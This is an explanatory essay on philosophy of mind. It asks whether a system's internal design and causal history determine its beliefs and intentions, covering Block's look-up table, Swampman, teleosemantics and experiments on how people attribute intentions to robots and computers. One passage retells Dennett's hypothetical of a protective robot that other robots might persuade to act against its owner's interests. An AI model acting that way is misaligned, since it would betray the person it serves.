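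A patient observer could tell the woman from the robot by their behaviour alone. If the woman hears that one of the firms has gone bankrupt, she'll probably decide, whereas news that the left charger is broken won't change what the robot does. This case shows that being undecided takes a fairly elaborate mechanism, but not that behaviourally equivalent systems could differ in whether they are undecided.

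Sloman supports that stronger claim with an argument about virtual machines. Engineers use this term for machines, such as chess programs and word processors, that exist because a physical computer is running in a certain way. Sloman points out that the processing in a virtual machine can be far richer than its visible behaviour, partly because its outputs can carry only limited information and partly because most of its internal processes are not directly connected to the outside. He thinks this refutes any theory that analyses mental phenomena in terms of dispositions to give certain outputs for certain inputs.

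Limited output isn't enough to establish this. A system's dispositions include how it would answer any question it might have been asked, so a thought it never expressed may still affect them. Sloman's argument requires internal processes that would not affect the output whatever the input was.

Before the searching chess engine moves its rook, it may try another move, find that it leads to stalemate, and reject it. The endgame table does none of this. If both programs play the same move after the same delay, and neither reports how it chose, no input will reveal the difference. Yet it seems that the engine considered the other move and the table did not, because considering a move happens at a particular time. The same is true of weighing two options or changing one's mind halfway through.

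This is a good reason to think that a system's internal design partly determines whether some attributions to it are true. It's less clear that this holds for belief. Someone can believe that Paris is in France while she is asleep, so believing isn't a process in the way that considering is. A follower of Dennett could accept that only the engine considers its moves and still hold that both programs believe the black king is in the corner.

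### McCarthy on hidden states

John McCarthy, another founder of artificial intelligence, also wanted more use of the design stance. In *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (1990), he set out to take it further than Dennett had, starting with language. He asked what language does for its users that other behaviour does not, and imagined designing a language to do it.

McCarthy's example is a surgeon and a nurse who have worked together many times. They can do most of their work in silence because each can see what is going on. But the nurse may not know which instrument the surgeon wants or exactly when, so the surgeon says "scalpel". McCarthy treats this word as elementary, not as short for a full sentence. Explaining what it accomplishes requires considering how it affects both people's mental states.

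Many linguists had tried to work only with observable sentences. McCarthy thought this limited what they could achieve, for three reasons. Biologists have made progress whenever they could look inside a system they previously had to treat as a black box. It would be extremely difficult to understand a computer program only as a mapping from sequences of inputs to sequences of outputs. And programmers who want programs to communicate rely on what is in the programs' memories. He admitted that postulating states nobody can yet observe makes mistakes more likely, but said we have to do it anyway.

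McCarthy is right that we need to postulate internal states, but someone could accept this and still think that behaviour determines which states a system has. Suppose a machine releases a ticket after every third coin. Anyone who knows how it responds to every sequence of coins can work out that it has at least three states, because its future responses depend on whether it has received zero, one or two coins since the last ticket. This method groups together all the histories after which the machine would behave in the same way, so it assigns the same states to any two behaviourally equivalent systems, including Aunt Bertha and the table that matches her.

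McCarthy didn't want to identify mental states with brain states or machine states, because he thought some features of a brain or a machine are irrelevant to its mental state. Block and Dennett could both accept this, but would disagree about which features are irrelevant.

### From design to dialogue

Sloman's 1988 complaint was about what a theory of agents should study, but Linson uses it to argue about which intentions we should attribute. He suggests that for any performance, we could define a "design space" of the models of cognition that would reasonably produce it. With enough effort, someone might build an entirely unrelated design that appeared to perform identically, but this wouldn't help us understand the original performance. Linson infers from this that we need not attribute the same intentions to a person in conversation and to a robot that uses only a look-up table, even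 if their dialogue is the same.

The inference is Linson's own, since the sentence he quotes from Sloman isn't about dialogue or look-up tables. Linson seems right that a list of everything Aunt Bertha would say doesn't explain how she thinks of it, just as someone with a perfect almanac could predict every eclipse without knowing the law of gravitation. But this premise is about understanding the person, and his conclusion is partly about the robot. Even if a table doesn't help explain Aunt Bertha's conversation, it may still have beliefs of its own.

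To reach the conclusion, Linson must also assume that when we attribute an intention to a speaker, we are making a claim about the kind of process that produced the words. Dennett denies this. Sloman's complaint that Dennett ignores design describes their disagreement but gives Dennett no reason to change his mind.

Sloman's later work partly supports Linson's argument. Suppose a woman hesitates before telling a joke because she wonders whether it will hurt her friend, and then tells a gentler one. The robot finds the gentler joke in its list and types it after the same pause. We can say that she thought about her friend's feelings and the robot didn't, for the same reason we can say that only the engine considered the other chess move. Linson's argument doesn't settle the separate question of whether the robot believes its replies are true.

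Sloman also compares only the dialogues that actually took place. If one more question would have exposed the robot, Dennett could also refuse to make the same attribution to the robot and the person, without knowing how either works. The objection matters only if the robot would have kept up with the person whatever anyone asked.

Linson makes a related point about a robot Dennett imagined. It contains an unconscious novel-writing machine and tells a story aloud in the first person, and the story more or less matches what happens to it. If someone locks it in a closet, it says it is locked in the closet. Dennett thinks we shouldn't call this fiction, because human brains work in effectively the same way, and that we should accept the robot as a person. Linson replies that people might accept it as one for either of two reasons. They may have mistaken the robot for a human and applied all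 their assumptions about humans to it. Or they may know it is a very sophisticated robot, perhaps with human-like wiring and upbringing, in which case they might count it as a person even when it is switched off.

His opposite example is a performance artist who sits completely still. Nothing the artist does would lead a visitor to think this is a person, but brain scans and other medical tests could show it. Linson is probably right that we rely on assumptions about design even when we think we are judging by behaviour alone. That makes design important as evidence, but it doesn't refute Dennett, since the artist would do plenty of things in other circumstances, such as getting up when the gallery closes.

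### Mechanisms that are too simple

Dennett (1988), in *Science, Philosophy, and Interpretation*, replied to the commentators in the same issue of the journal. Bennett quotes two remarks from the reply that bear on Sloman's complaint, though neither mentions Sloman. In one, Dennett says that behaviour that seemed explicable by belief and desire may turn out to have "a deflated interpretation". In the other, he says that confirming "a much too simple mechanical explanation" does count against the intentional account.

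This seems at first to conflict with Dennett's claim that something can be an intentional system "whatever its innards". Bennett also quotes him as saying that no intentional system "of any interest" could exist without a great deal of structural and processing complexity. Bennett would replace "of any interest" and say that no *genuinely* intentional system could. So Dennett doesn't think the mechanism is irrelevant, and he needs to explain how it matters.

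An example in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* suggests how he could. Bennett describes an animal that catches flies with its tongue, apparently because it wants to eat them and thinks this is how to do it. Suppose scientists then find that one fairly simple mechanism controls all this behaviour by linking the tongue's movement to the fly's distance and direction. Bennett says thoughtful people might respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!", and would take the discovery as evidence against the explanation in terms of wants and thoughts.

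Dennett can agree, because we can also use the discovery to predict behaviour that nobody has observed. An animal with only this mechanism won't wait beside rotting fruit for flies to arrive, or learn to approach them from behind. Facts about the mechanism are evidence about the animal's dispositions, and the success of the intentional stance still depends on those dispositions.

Bennett's own explanation relies on his requirement that wants and thoughts should unify behaviour that otherwise has little in common. An animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water doesn't meet this requirement. One sentence about the chemical and the tentacles covers all of this behaviour, so we have no reason to say that the animal wants food.

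Block's conversing machine doesn't seem too simple in this sense. The instruction to find a matching string and copy out the next line is short, but we can't use it to predict the machine's replies without the entries. Saying that the machine believes Bertha's husband is called Herb covers an enormous number of entries. So Dennett can count the fly-catcher's simple mechanism against treating it as a believer and still treat the table as one. This doesn't answer Sloman, who thinks that how a system works matters even when its behaviour is complicated.

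### No single line between minds and other things

Sloman thinks design matters, but he doesn't use it to separate things that have minds from things that don't. He argues that concepts such as "consciousness", "emotion", "intelligence" and "understanding" are cluster concepts. Each covers a large, ill-defined collection of capabilities, and there may be no subset that is necessary or sufficient. If so, some questions about which animals or machines are conscious have no definite answer, and he calls it pointless to ask which definition is correct. People who disagree about whether a wince shows that a foetus feels pain, for example, often disagree about what would count as evidence, so more observations won't settle the matter.

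Sloman proposes developing a theory of the architecture first and deriving more precise concepts from it. Similarly, when chemists learnt about the structure of atoms, they kept the words "iron" and "carbon" but could also distinguish isotopes. He admits that the comparison is only partial, because all matter has the same basic architecture, whereas there are many kinds of mind. Researchers who study emotions in rats and in human adults may therefore be using one word for two different things.

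Someone who followed this advice would list what the look-up table can and can't do internally. It can store and compare strings, but it can't consider an answer and reject it, or notice that it has contradicted itself. She might then see no point in asking whether it is *really* intelligent, whereas Block is sure that it isn't. Sloman's approach supports Linson's view that the person and the robot are importantly different, but it gives no general rule for deciding when a system has no intentions at all.

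McDermott (2009), in *What Does A Sloman Want?*, responded to a later paper in which Sloman proposed an alternative to working on machine consciousness. He agreed with much of the paper but complained that philosophers who leave their old discipline often stop choosing their words carefully, so that it is difficult to know what "a Dennett, a Rorty, or, alas, a Sloman really means". Catherine Legg also commented on the paper, in *Engineering Philosophy*, and remarked that philosophers are reluctant to give up the concept of consciousness to roboticists and biologists.

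Sloman claims repeatedly that once scientists have explained every competence people associate with consciousness, there will be nothing left to explain. But his list of things to explain comes to include desires, preferences and the ability to think about numbers, which some readers will suspect already involve consciousness. He also says that researchers rarely know at the start what they need to explain, and then that they can't make progress without a good set of concepts for comparing designs. McDermott thinks these two claims contradict each other.

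The contradiction may be only apparent, because an engineer can need clear terms for describing mechanisms before she has a clear idea of what "consciousness" means. McDermott's point about the competences is stronger, because if we can't say which abilities belong on the list, we can't tell when the explanation is complete. He still shares Sloman's basic outlook. In the same comment he calls it ridiculous that a science "based on opening up the head" should need a test of intelligence that looks only at behaviour.

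### "Whether by evolution or engineers"

The 1988 complaint is also ambiguous, since it could be about internal design or design history. But Sloman mentions evolution and engineers as alternatives, which suggests that he cared more about the resulting design than about what produced it. His arguments fit that reading. If a freak accident assembled an exact copy of the searching engine, the copy would try and reject the same moves. So the objection may show that internal design is part of what makes some attributions true, but not that design history is.

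In Sloman's approach, a system's history is still useful evidence of its mechanisms. Someone who knows that the reactive layer evolved first can expect to find it in animals that lack the newer layers. Sloman expects rats and humans to share many mechanisms, partly because they have a common evolutionary history.

Dennett sometimes gave history a much larger role than he did in 1971, when he remarked that chess computers count as intentional systems wherever they came from. Bennett quotes a passage from Dennett's 1987 book in which he says we can't sustain attributions of intentional states to people without assumptions about "what Mother Nature had in mind". On this view, what an animal believes depends partly on what natural selection favoured its features for.

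Bennett agrees that an animal's beliefs depend on its relations to its surroundings, including how it would behave in other environments, but he denies that we need to add facts about evolution. He asks how, if Dennett were right, people could have attributed thoughts to one another for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. This objection isn't decisive, since people also recognised water for centuries before they knew what it was made of. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) concentrated on this dispute and warned that his brief reply would satisfy nobody, including himself.

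Design history may also matter to whether something counts as a malfunction. We say that the delivery robot's dead memory chip has failed because its makers meant it to store things. If an accident produced a robot with an identical dead chip, that robot would push at the locked door in the same way, but it isn't obvious that anything in it would have gone wrong. Anyone who wants to explain mistakes as malfunctions therefore has to say what determines a part's function, and engineers usually answer that it is what someone designed the part to do.

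The same difficulty arises in determining what a state is about. Sloman says that a system's internal mechanisms only partly determine what its symbols refer to. A symbol for the Eiffel Tower in a mind or a computer refers to the tower partly because of the system's spatial and causal relations to it. Most people who have never been to Paris are connected to the tower through photographs they once saw and things other people told them.

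## Theories on which history fixes what a state is about

A duplicate of a woman could be internally identical to her and stand where she is standing now, yet lack the connection to the Eiffel Tower that she got from an old photograph. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagines such a duplicate of himself in a 1987 essay, reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001).

Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and returns their greetings in English. He moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

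Davidson thinks there is a difference between himself and Swampman. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and he can't know their names or remember Davidson's house. He can't mean what Davidson means by "house", because he never learned the word in circumstances that would give it that meaning, or any meaning. Davidson adds that he doesn't see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he makes or have any thoughts.

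The claims about recognising and remembering are easy to accept, because nobody can remember a house she has never seen, however vividly she pictures it. But they don't support the much stronger claim that Swampman has no thoughts, since a woman with a false memory of Venice is still thinking. Davidson qualifies the stronger claim in a footnote. He isn't suggesting that something made by accident or by engineers could never think, and says that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history. On this view, Swampman lacks thoughts because he hasn't yet interacted with the world, not because of his strange origin.

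Davidson argues from how words get their meanings. If sightings of the moon, and nothing else, cause someone to accept a sentence, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". People can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but Davidson thinks all language and thought must rest somewhere on direct historical connections of this kind.

He also discusses Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that water is replaced by a different substance that looks just like it, which Davidson calls "twater". A woman on Earth and her physical double on Twin Earth both say "water", but one refers to water and the other to twater. Since their surroundings differ too, this doesn't isolate the effect of the past. But Davidson notes that if the two women have switched planets, each is wrong when she says "Here's a glass of water". Suppose the traveller from Earth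 has just arrived, and she and a native of Twin Earth both say this while looking at the same glass of twater. The native's statement is true and the traveller's is false, although they match in mechanism and surroundings. This is better evidence than Swampman that history can be constitutive, because nobody doubts that both women are thinking.

Davidson compares such thoughts to sunburn. Two people may have indistinguishable burns, but only the one burned by the sun is sunburned, even though sunburn is a condition of the skin. Similarly, a thought could be a state of the brain and still count as a thought about water only because of what caused it. But both people are burned, and a doctor would treat them alike. Someone who disagrees with Davidson about Swampman can therefore say that thinking is like being burned, and that only thinking about Davidson's house is like being sunburned.

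### How selection could give a state a function

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which what a state is about depends on the function it got from its history of selection or learning. Its best-known defenders include Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Fred Dretske. They start from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept earlier animals alive and explains why animals have hearts today.

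The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes Neander's 1991 definition of proper function. Roughly, the proper function of a part is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for it. On this definition, a part can have a function that it is now unable to perform. If Joe's pineal gland is diseased and can't secrete melatonin, secreting melatonin is still its function, which is why doctors say it is malfunctioning.

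Teleosemantics treats error in a similar way. A frog, for example, flicks out its tongue at passing insects:

1. In ancestral frogs, some state of the visual system tended to occur when an insect flew past, and it triggered a snap of the tongue.
2. Frogs with this arrangement ate more insects and left more offspring, which is why frogs have it today.
3. The state therefore has the function of occurring when there is an insect to catch.
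4. If it occurs when there is no insect, it misrepresents what is there.

Dretske proposed that learning within an animal's lifetime can fix what its internal states are about. He began with a doorbell, whose ring indicates that someone is pressing the button. If a short circuit causes the ring, it doesn't indicate a visitor, although it is supposed to. People decide what a doorbell's ring is supposed to indicate, but Dretske argued that conditioning can settle this for an animal's internal state by giving the state control over a movement because of what it indicates. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire such states by learning but couldn't have them at the moment of its creation, which is also roughly Davidson's view of Swampman.

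### The frog and the pellet

Suppose an experimenter tosses a small lead pellet past a frog, and the frog catches and swallows it. Most people would say the frog mistook the pellet for a fly. But the frog snaps at almost anything small, dark and moving, so someone could say that the state that makes it snap is about flies or pellets, and that it made no mistake. If anything that triggers the state can be added to its content in this way, the frog is never wrong.

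Counting what frogs snap at most often doesn't solve the problem. In a pond, perhaps 98 of every 100 snaps are at insects, but in a laboratory that supplies only lead pellets, none are. If the most frequent cause of snapping fixed the content, the laboratory frog's snaps at pellets would eventually count as correct, even though the frog was starving. Step 3 gives a better answer, because swallowing lead never helped any frog's ancestors.

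Bennett thinks present behaviour can sometimes settle what a state is about without appeal to evolutionary history. He imagines an animal that catches flies and sometimes takes in a bit of bark blown past by the wind. Each time, it might think it is getting a fly, or think "fly" for flies and "bark" for bark, or think it is getting one or the other, or merely think it is getting something small and dark. It makes mistakes only on the first interpretation. Bennett suggests looking at what else the animal does. If it also eats flies in other ways, but passes up every other chance to eat bark, it evidently wants flies and took the bark for one.

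Real frogs do badly on this test. They will starve among dead flies because they respond only to things that move. Bennett could accept this result, since he thinks an animal with no other relevant behaviour may not have beliefs about flies at all. He needs a way to attribute errors to some animals, and it doesn't matter much if the frog isn't one of them.

In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) argues that present dispositions can't fix what anyone's thoughts are about. Suppose we say that Swampman is thinking of Davidson's wife because he is disposed to respond to her. He may also respond to her sister Elise, glimpsed in the garden, and never discover the mistake. To call this a mistake, we have to say which of his possible responses determine whom he is thinking of. It isn't clear whether we should include his responses to Davidson's wife in a perfect disguise, or to a lookalike in Australia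 whom he could fly out to meet. Nor is it clear whether his responses to mechanical rabbits at Disneyland count when we ask what his rabbit thoughts are about.

Counting only Swampman's responses in normal conditions doesn't solve the problem, because what counts as normal for using a concept depends on the past, and Swampman has none. Conditions that are normal for human beings in general are not enough. A man at a magicians' convention has air to breathe and light to see by, but he will still get a lot wrong. Millikan points out that people learn to recognise things in different circumstances. She can tell a beech from an elm in reasonable light because of how she learned to, while a laboratory technician has learned to read instruments that she can't.

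Millikan admits that her argument puts the burden of proof on her opponents by challenging them to say which conditions count. Bennett's test is a partial answer. If Swampman greeted Elise warmly and then stepped back in embarrassment when he saw her face, we would have a present reason to say he had made a mistake. The test wouldn't help if he never got a closer look.

History doesn't always settle what a state is about, either. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to these theories is that they can't assign determinate functions. The frog's mechanism survived because it caught flies, caught food, and responded to small dark moving things, which were usually food. All three descriptions fit the same history. Millikan favours food and Neander favours the small dark moving thing. On Neander's view, the frog that snaps at the pellet has represented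 it correctly, even though the pellet isn't edible. So selection explains how representations could be right or wrong, but defenders of teleosemantics still disagree about whether this frog, their standard example, has made a mistake.

### The vending machine in Panama

In his 1987 book, Dennett describes a soft-drink machine built to accept US quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state he calls Q. Certain slugs also put it into Q, and its owners count those cases as errors. Someone then ships the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 came from the same metal stock as US quarters, and vending machines can't distinguish them. The machine works exactly as before, but its owners now count balboas as correct and US quarters as slugs.

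According to Dennett, if the local Pepsi franchise-holder chose the machine because it could detect balboas, the machine correctly detects the first balboa put into it, even after ten years of service in the United States. If it reached Panama by mistake, its first response to a balboa means nothing, though someone may soon notice how useful the machine is and start using it to detect balboas.

Many philosophers would accept this for a vending machine, because they think its states have only the meaning that people lend them. Human thoughts, they think, have meaning of their own, which Dennett calls "original intentionality". To challenge this distinction, he imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and have yourself frozen inside a robot that must protect you until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, and bargain with other robots, which may even persuade it to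 act against your interests. Dennett argues that if its states have only borrowed meaning because you built it for your own purpose, the same must be true of our thoughts. Our bodies were built by natural selection as machines for preserving genes, and our thoughts get their meaning from that process, although natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing.

He concludes that where use and selection leave a question of meaning open, no deeper fact settles it. He applies this to Twin Earth cases too. If a man arrives on a planet where animals called "schmorses" look just like horses, and he sees one, there may be no fact about whether he believes it is a horse or a schmorse.

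Bennett finds three faults in Dennett's example of a coin-operated machine. The owners' wishes aren't facts about the machine's origin, whereas natural selection is a fact about an animal's. The machine is so simple that we lose nothing by saying it never makes errors. It also has no goal, since it does nothing to get coins. Dennett replied that he chose a very simple device so that nobody would think there was a deep fact about which coins it gets wrong. He challenged his critics to find a further principle that settles the more complicated cases.

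The first fault matters most here. The machine's content changes when its owners change, so the example mainly shows that present use matters. A machine built for Panama and an American one chosen by the franchise-holder would both be balboa detectors, despite their different pasts. History makes a difference only in a narrow case. Suppose the franchise-holder picked one machine and then died, and a storm left an identical one beside it. By Dennett's reasoning, the chosen machine correctly detects the first balboa put into it, while the same response in the other machine means nothing.

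Even there, Dennett's commitment to history is weak. He says that what a thing does well is usually a better guide to what it is for than how it came about. A panda's "thumb" is a modified wrist bone, but it strips bamboo so well that its job is obvious. Millikan couldn't accept this as a general method, because it would give Swampman's eyes the function of seeing.

### Swampman seems to think

Defenders of Swampman say he obviously thinks. Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, imagines asking him whether he should keep his steady job prowling swamps or risk a career in philosophy. Swampman would weigh the job market and give a thoughtful answer, because Davidson would have done so.

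Millikan replies with a theory of "real kinds", which are groups whose members are alike for a good reason, so that studying a few tells us about the rest. Students can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection removes most harmful changes. Davidson and Swampman form a tiny real kind, since they have the same inner structure. Davidson and you also belong to one, since you are both human. But it doesn't follow that you and Swampman belong to one. We can infer that Swampman salivates from the fact that Davidson does, but there is no further reason why Swampman should resemble humans in general.

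Millikan goes further and concludes that Swampman "thinks not at all". She argues that nothing in his body has a function, so thinking is no more his brain's function than making good soup for cannibals. Nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely.

The argument about kinds gives a reason to exclude Swampman from human psychology, but it doesn't show that he has no thoughts. Block's Martians, if they existed, wouldn't belong to the human kind either, yet Millikan would presumably accept that they think because they have their own evolutionary history. Denying that Swampman thinks requires the further premise that an activity with no purpose isn't thinking, which his defenders reject.

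Papineau's *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* treats teleosemantics as a scientific reduction, like the discovery that water is H₂O. Imagining a different substance that looks like water doesn't refute that discovery, and Papineau thinks imagining a thinker with no history doesn't refute teleosemantics either. This defends the theory against the intuition that such a being could think, but the theory still needs positive evidence, which chemists had plenty of before they disregarded anyone's intuitions about water.

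In *Get Real*, Dennett dismisses Swampman, as he does Block's machine, because a theory of belief needn't cover everything that is logically possible. If he is right, Swampman can't support Davidson's view either. Millikan, more playfully, wonders whether Swampman is even possible. She suggests that the most respectable way to make him would be to reverse the decay of a corpse, but then he would come out running backwards, with light streaming from his eyes and his dinner turning back into fresh hamburgers.

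*Functions and mental representation* replaces the lightning with genetic engineering. It describes a way to produce human-like individuals who aren't products of natural selection in the sense these theories require, and concludes that representation had better not depend on natural selection. This case is harder to dismiss as fantasy, but it isn't a problem for Davidson or Dretske, since such people would grow up and learn about the world like anyone else.

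Richmond accepts that Swampman can't serve as an example of something with representations, because whether he has any is in dispute. Richmond proposes using Swampman to test explanations instead. People with damage to a certain part of the visual cortex have trouble recognising objects but not grasping them, so neuroscientists infer that grasping doesn't rely on that part. Similarly, we can remove history from an explanation in cognitive science and see whether the explanation still works. If an account of how Davidson finds his way home works equally well for Swampman, it didn't rely on Davidson's past, and the notion of representation it uses needn't involve selection. Richmond concludes that the Swampman thought experiment withstands the standard replies.

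The result of Richmond's test depends on which explanation we test. We can explain how the map in Davidson's head guides him home without mentioning his past. But we need his past to explain why the map matches the streets, since he learned them, whereas Swampman's map matches by luck. A defender of teleosemantics can say that the notion of representation belongs to this second explanation. Richmond's test doesn't settle whether it does, but it shifts the argument to how scientists use the notion.

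The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* keeps part of teleosemantics but allows that Swampman has thoughts. It argues that his thoughts have meaning because we can understand them well by treating them as optimised to match the world, just as we understand a chess grandmaster's moves by supposing that she wants to win. This view is close to the intentional stance and does not require that any optimising took place. Fabian Hundertmark (2023) argues that all versions of teleosemantics that drop history face a dilemma.

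### Can the past explain what someone does now?

Hundertmark's *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* also lists complaints about the historical versions. One is that we often don't know the relevant history, so we couldn't know what anyone's thoughts are about. But people may be able to recognise beliefs without knowing what makes them beliefs, just as they recognised water before they knew its chemical composition.

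A more serious complaint is that content would have no effect on behavior if history fixed it. Suppose Davidson and Swampman both look out at the rain and pick up an umbrella. The same pattern of nerve signals moves both arms, and the past can affect the arms only through the structure it has left behind. If Davidson believes that it is raining and Swampman believes nothing, Davidson's belief seems to make no difference to what he does.

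Dretske's answer separates two questions about a thermostat. The heating comes on now because the room has cooled, but cooling turns on the heating rather than the lights because an electrician wired the thermostat that way. Likewise, a rat may go to its food tray when it hears a tone because of how its brain is now wired, and have that wiring because the tone used to come before food. The rat's state has come to control this movement because of what that state indicated in the past. There would be no such explanation for a rat created by lightning.

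This gives content something to explain, but not quite what the critics wanted it to explain. If we know the rat's present wiring, learning about its past won't improve our prediction of its next move. Many other historical properties make no difference to prediction either. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, but it would buy the same cup of coffee as a real note. However, people don't explain why a machine took a note by saying that the note was genuine, whereas they do explain why someone took an umbrella by saying that she believed it was raining. Teleosemantics has to treat the explanation about the umbrella as an appeal to her past, which it doesn't sound like.

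Bennett uses history differently, to justify predictions about behavior. Suppose an animal has got food by running, swimming and climbing, and now it would have to dig. To predict that it will dig, we need some reason to think its earlier successes weren't coincidences. Evolution can provide one, because selection keeps mechanisms that get food. Learning can too, if the animal has found out what digging does. Bennett therefore says that intentionality rests on either learning or evolution. But someone who knew how the animal's brain worked could make the same prediction without knowing its history, so Bennett's argument may show only that history is good evidence.

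### How long would Swampman need?

If Swampman needs time before his states are about anything, we can ask how much. Jerry Fodor raised this problem for Dretske, who has to separate the period in which a state is acquiring its meaning from the later period in which it can be mistaken. Fodor questioned whether anything marks the end of the first period. It is also unclear when a function is lost. An emu's wings no longer have the function of flight, and some philosophers explain this by saying that only recent selection counts, but they set no sharp limit on what is recent. We can likewise ask how much training a language model needs before its states are about anything.

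A vague boundary isn't a serious objection in itself, since the boundary between childhood and adulthood is vague too. The theories also disagree about whether Swampman could come to think about particular things. On Davidson's account, he may be able to think about a friend after a few meetings. Millikan holds that reference requires an appropriate evolutionary history as well as a personal one, and Swampman can't gain an evolutionary history through experience.

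The period before Swampman acquires thoughts is more awkward for Davidson. On his first afternoon, Swampman sets off for the airport, finds the road closed, gives up on a late bus and phones for a taxi. Davidson has to say that no thoughts guided any of this, and that thoughts will guide the same sort of trip a month later, even though the same mechanisms will produce both.

### Having a content and being an agent

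The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of what makes something a representation at all from the question of why it has one content instead of another, and says that teleological theories of content are mainly about the second. The traveller on Twin Earth is also evidence on the second question, because her past determines whether she is thinking of water or twater, assuming she is thinking of something.

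Swampman's lack of a past doesn't imply that he is thinking of nothing. If nothing ties his word "water" to water rather than twater, we could say that it is unsettled which of them he means. He might still be thinking of something wet and drinkable. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* considers a suggestion of this kind and disputes an argument for it by the philosopher Joe Levine. Ruling out the suggestion requires Millikan's stronger claim that present dispositions place no limits at all on what a thought is about. That claim seems too strong given the airport example, in which Swampman tries three routes that have little in common except their destination.

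Bennett looks for the same three attempts when he asks whether a creature has goals, and Swampman has whatever architecture Sloman would find in Davidson. An agent needs some content, but that content need not be precise enough to distinguish water from twater, or Davidson's wife from a perfect double. The frog, by contrast, has millions of years of selection behind it but may have no plans. Some critics even doubt that such a history gives it mental content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, discuss Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's charge that teleosemantics explains only a relation between cognitive states and the world that is poorer than mental content.

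The case that history matters is therefore much stronger for what a state is about than for whether a system is an agent. A name in the look-up table that records Alice's answers may refer to her husband, while the same name in the table that has identical entries but arose by chance refers to nobody. This difference wouldn't make either table better at forming a plan.

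## Experiments on how people attribute intentions

Philosophers who write about Swampman or the look-up table mostly rely on their own intuitions. Psychologists have run experiments with a similar structure on people who have usually never heard of either case. They present the same moves, glances or music under different descriptions and see whether people react differently. Since the performance is the same, any difference comes from what people believe about its source.

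### Random moves from a person or a computer

Gallagher, Jack and colleagues (2002), in *Imaging the Intentional Stance in a Competitive Game*, scanned the brains of volunteers while they played a computerised version of stone, paper, scissors. The volunteers believed they were playing against the experimenter in one condition and against a computer in the other, but during the scans they faced a random sequence of moves in both. Only one region, the anterior paracingulate cortex near the front of the brain, was more active when the volunteers thought they were facing the experimenter. Several earlier studies had found activity there when people were thinking about someone's mental states.

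A player facing random moves wins a third of the rounds on average, whatever she does, so trying to work out what the opponent wanted didn't help the volunteers predict its moves. They were like a listener who hears the random robot play "Rudolph" and wonders what it meant.

The two supposed opponents differed in more than one way. The experimenter was human and could choose each move freely, whereas the computer was neither human nor, as far as the volunteers knew, doing more than following simple rules. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, separated these differences. They told 24 students at the University of Birmingham that they would face four opponents:

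- a professional player who was trying to win
- a person who followed a script
- an artificial intelligence program that analysed the student's strategy
- a program that followed a script.

Each student played 50 rounds against each opponent, and all the moves were again random. To make the human opponents more believable, the experimenters had them miss a move 3% of the time. When questioned afterwards, no student expressed doubt about who the opponents were.

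Opponents who were supposedly trying to win produced more brain activity than scripted ones in several regions, including the anterior paracingulate cortex and the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, on both sides of the brain. Some of the same regions were more active when the students read about people with false beliefs than when they read about out-of-date photographs. Human opponents produced more activity than computer opponents only in the anterior paracingulate cortex and the right temporoparietal junction.

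The students therefore seem to have distinguished between opponents who work out their moves and opponents who copy them from a list, even when both were computers. This resembles Block's distinction between thinking and looking up an answer, except that a script written in advance doesn't depend on what the other player does, whereas Block's machine has a suitable reply to everything. The students may have cared only about a difference in behaviour, namely whether the opponent could respond to them.

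Brain activity is also indirect evidence of what someone is thinking. An opponent who studies your strategy gives you more to remember and plan for, and Abu-Akel and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the extra activity. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, describes a 2012 study with a different result. Chaminade and colleagues told people that a small humanoid robot was intelligent and had a strategy for winning the same game, but the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporal-parietal area responded to a human opponent and not to the robot. So it remains uncertain whether people think about a clever machine's strategy in the same way as a person's.

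### Following a robot's eyes

People tend to look where someone else is looking. In *I See What You Mean*, Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012) measured how much this tendency depends on what people believe about the face. Participants saw a photograph of a woman or a robot in the middle of a screen. The eyes then shifted to one side or stayed straight ahead, and the letter F or T appeared on the left or right. Participants pressed the key for that letter as quickly as they could.

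The eyes were equally likely to point towards the letter or away from it, so their direction gave no information about where the letter was. But people usually responded slightly faster when the eyes had pointed towards the letter. This difference in response time measures how strongly the eyes drew their attention.

In the first experiment, with 23 people in the analysis, participants knew only that they would see a human or a robot. The woman's gaze made a difference of 14 milliseconds and the robot's a difference of 5. In the second experiment, 47 people in two groups saw the same photographs with different instructions. One group was told that a human was controlling the robot's eyes, and the robot's gaze then made a difference of 15 milliseconds, about the same as the woman's. The other group was told that the woman was a human-like mannequin, and both faces then made a difference of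 only 4 milliseconds. A third experiment, in which people had to say where the letter was instead of which letter, gave the same pattern.

These are small differences in responses that took about 450 milliseconds, but beliefs seem to affect attention very early. Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng (2016), in *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, describe a follow-up that recorded electrical activity in the brain and found an effect of belief between 100 and 140 milliseconds. Wiese and colleagues also cite an experiment with a drawing that people could see as either a car with wheels or a face with a hat. The drawing directed viewers' attention only when they believed it showed a face.

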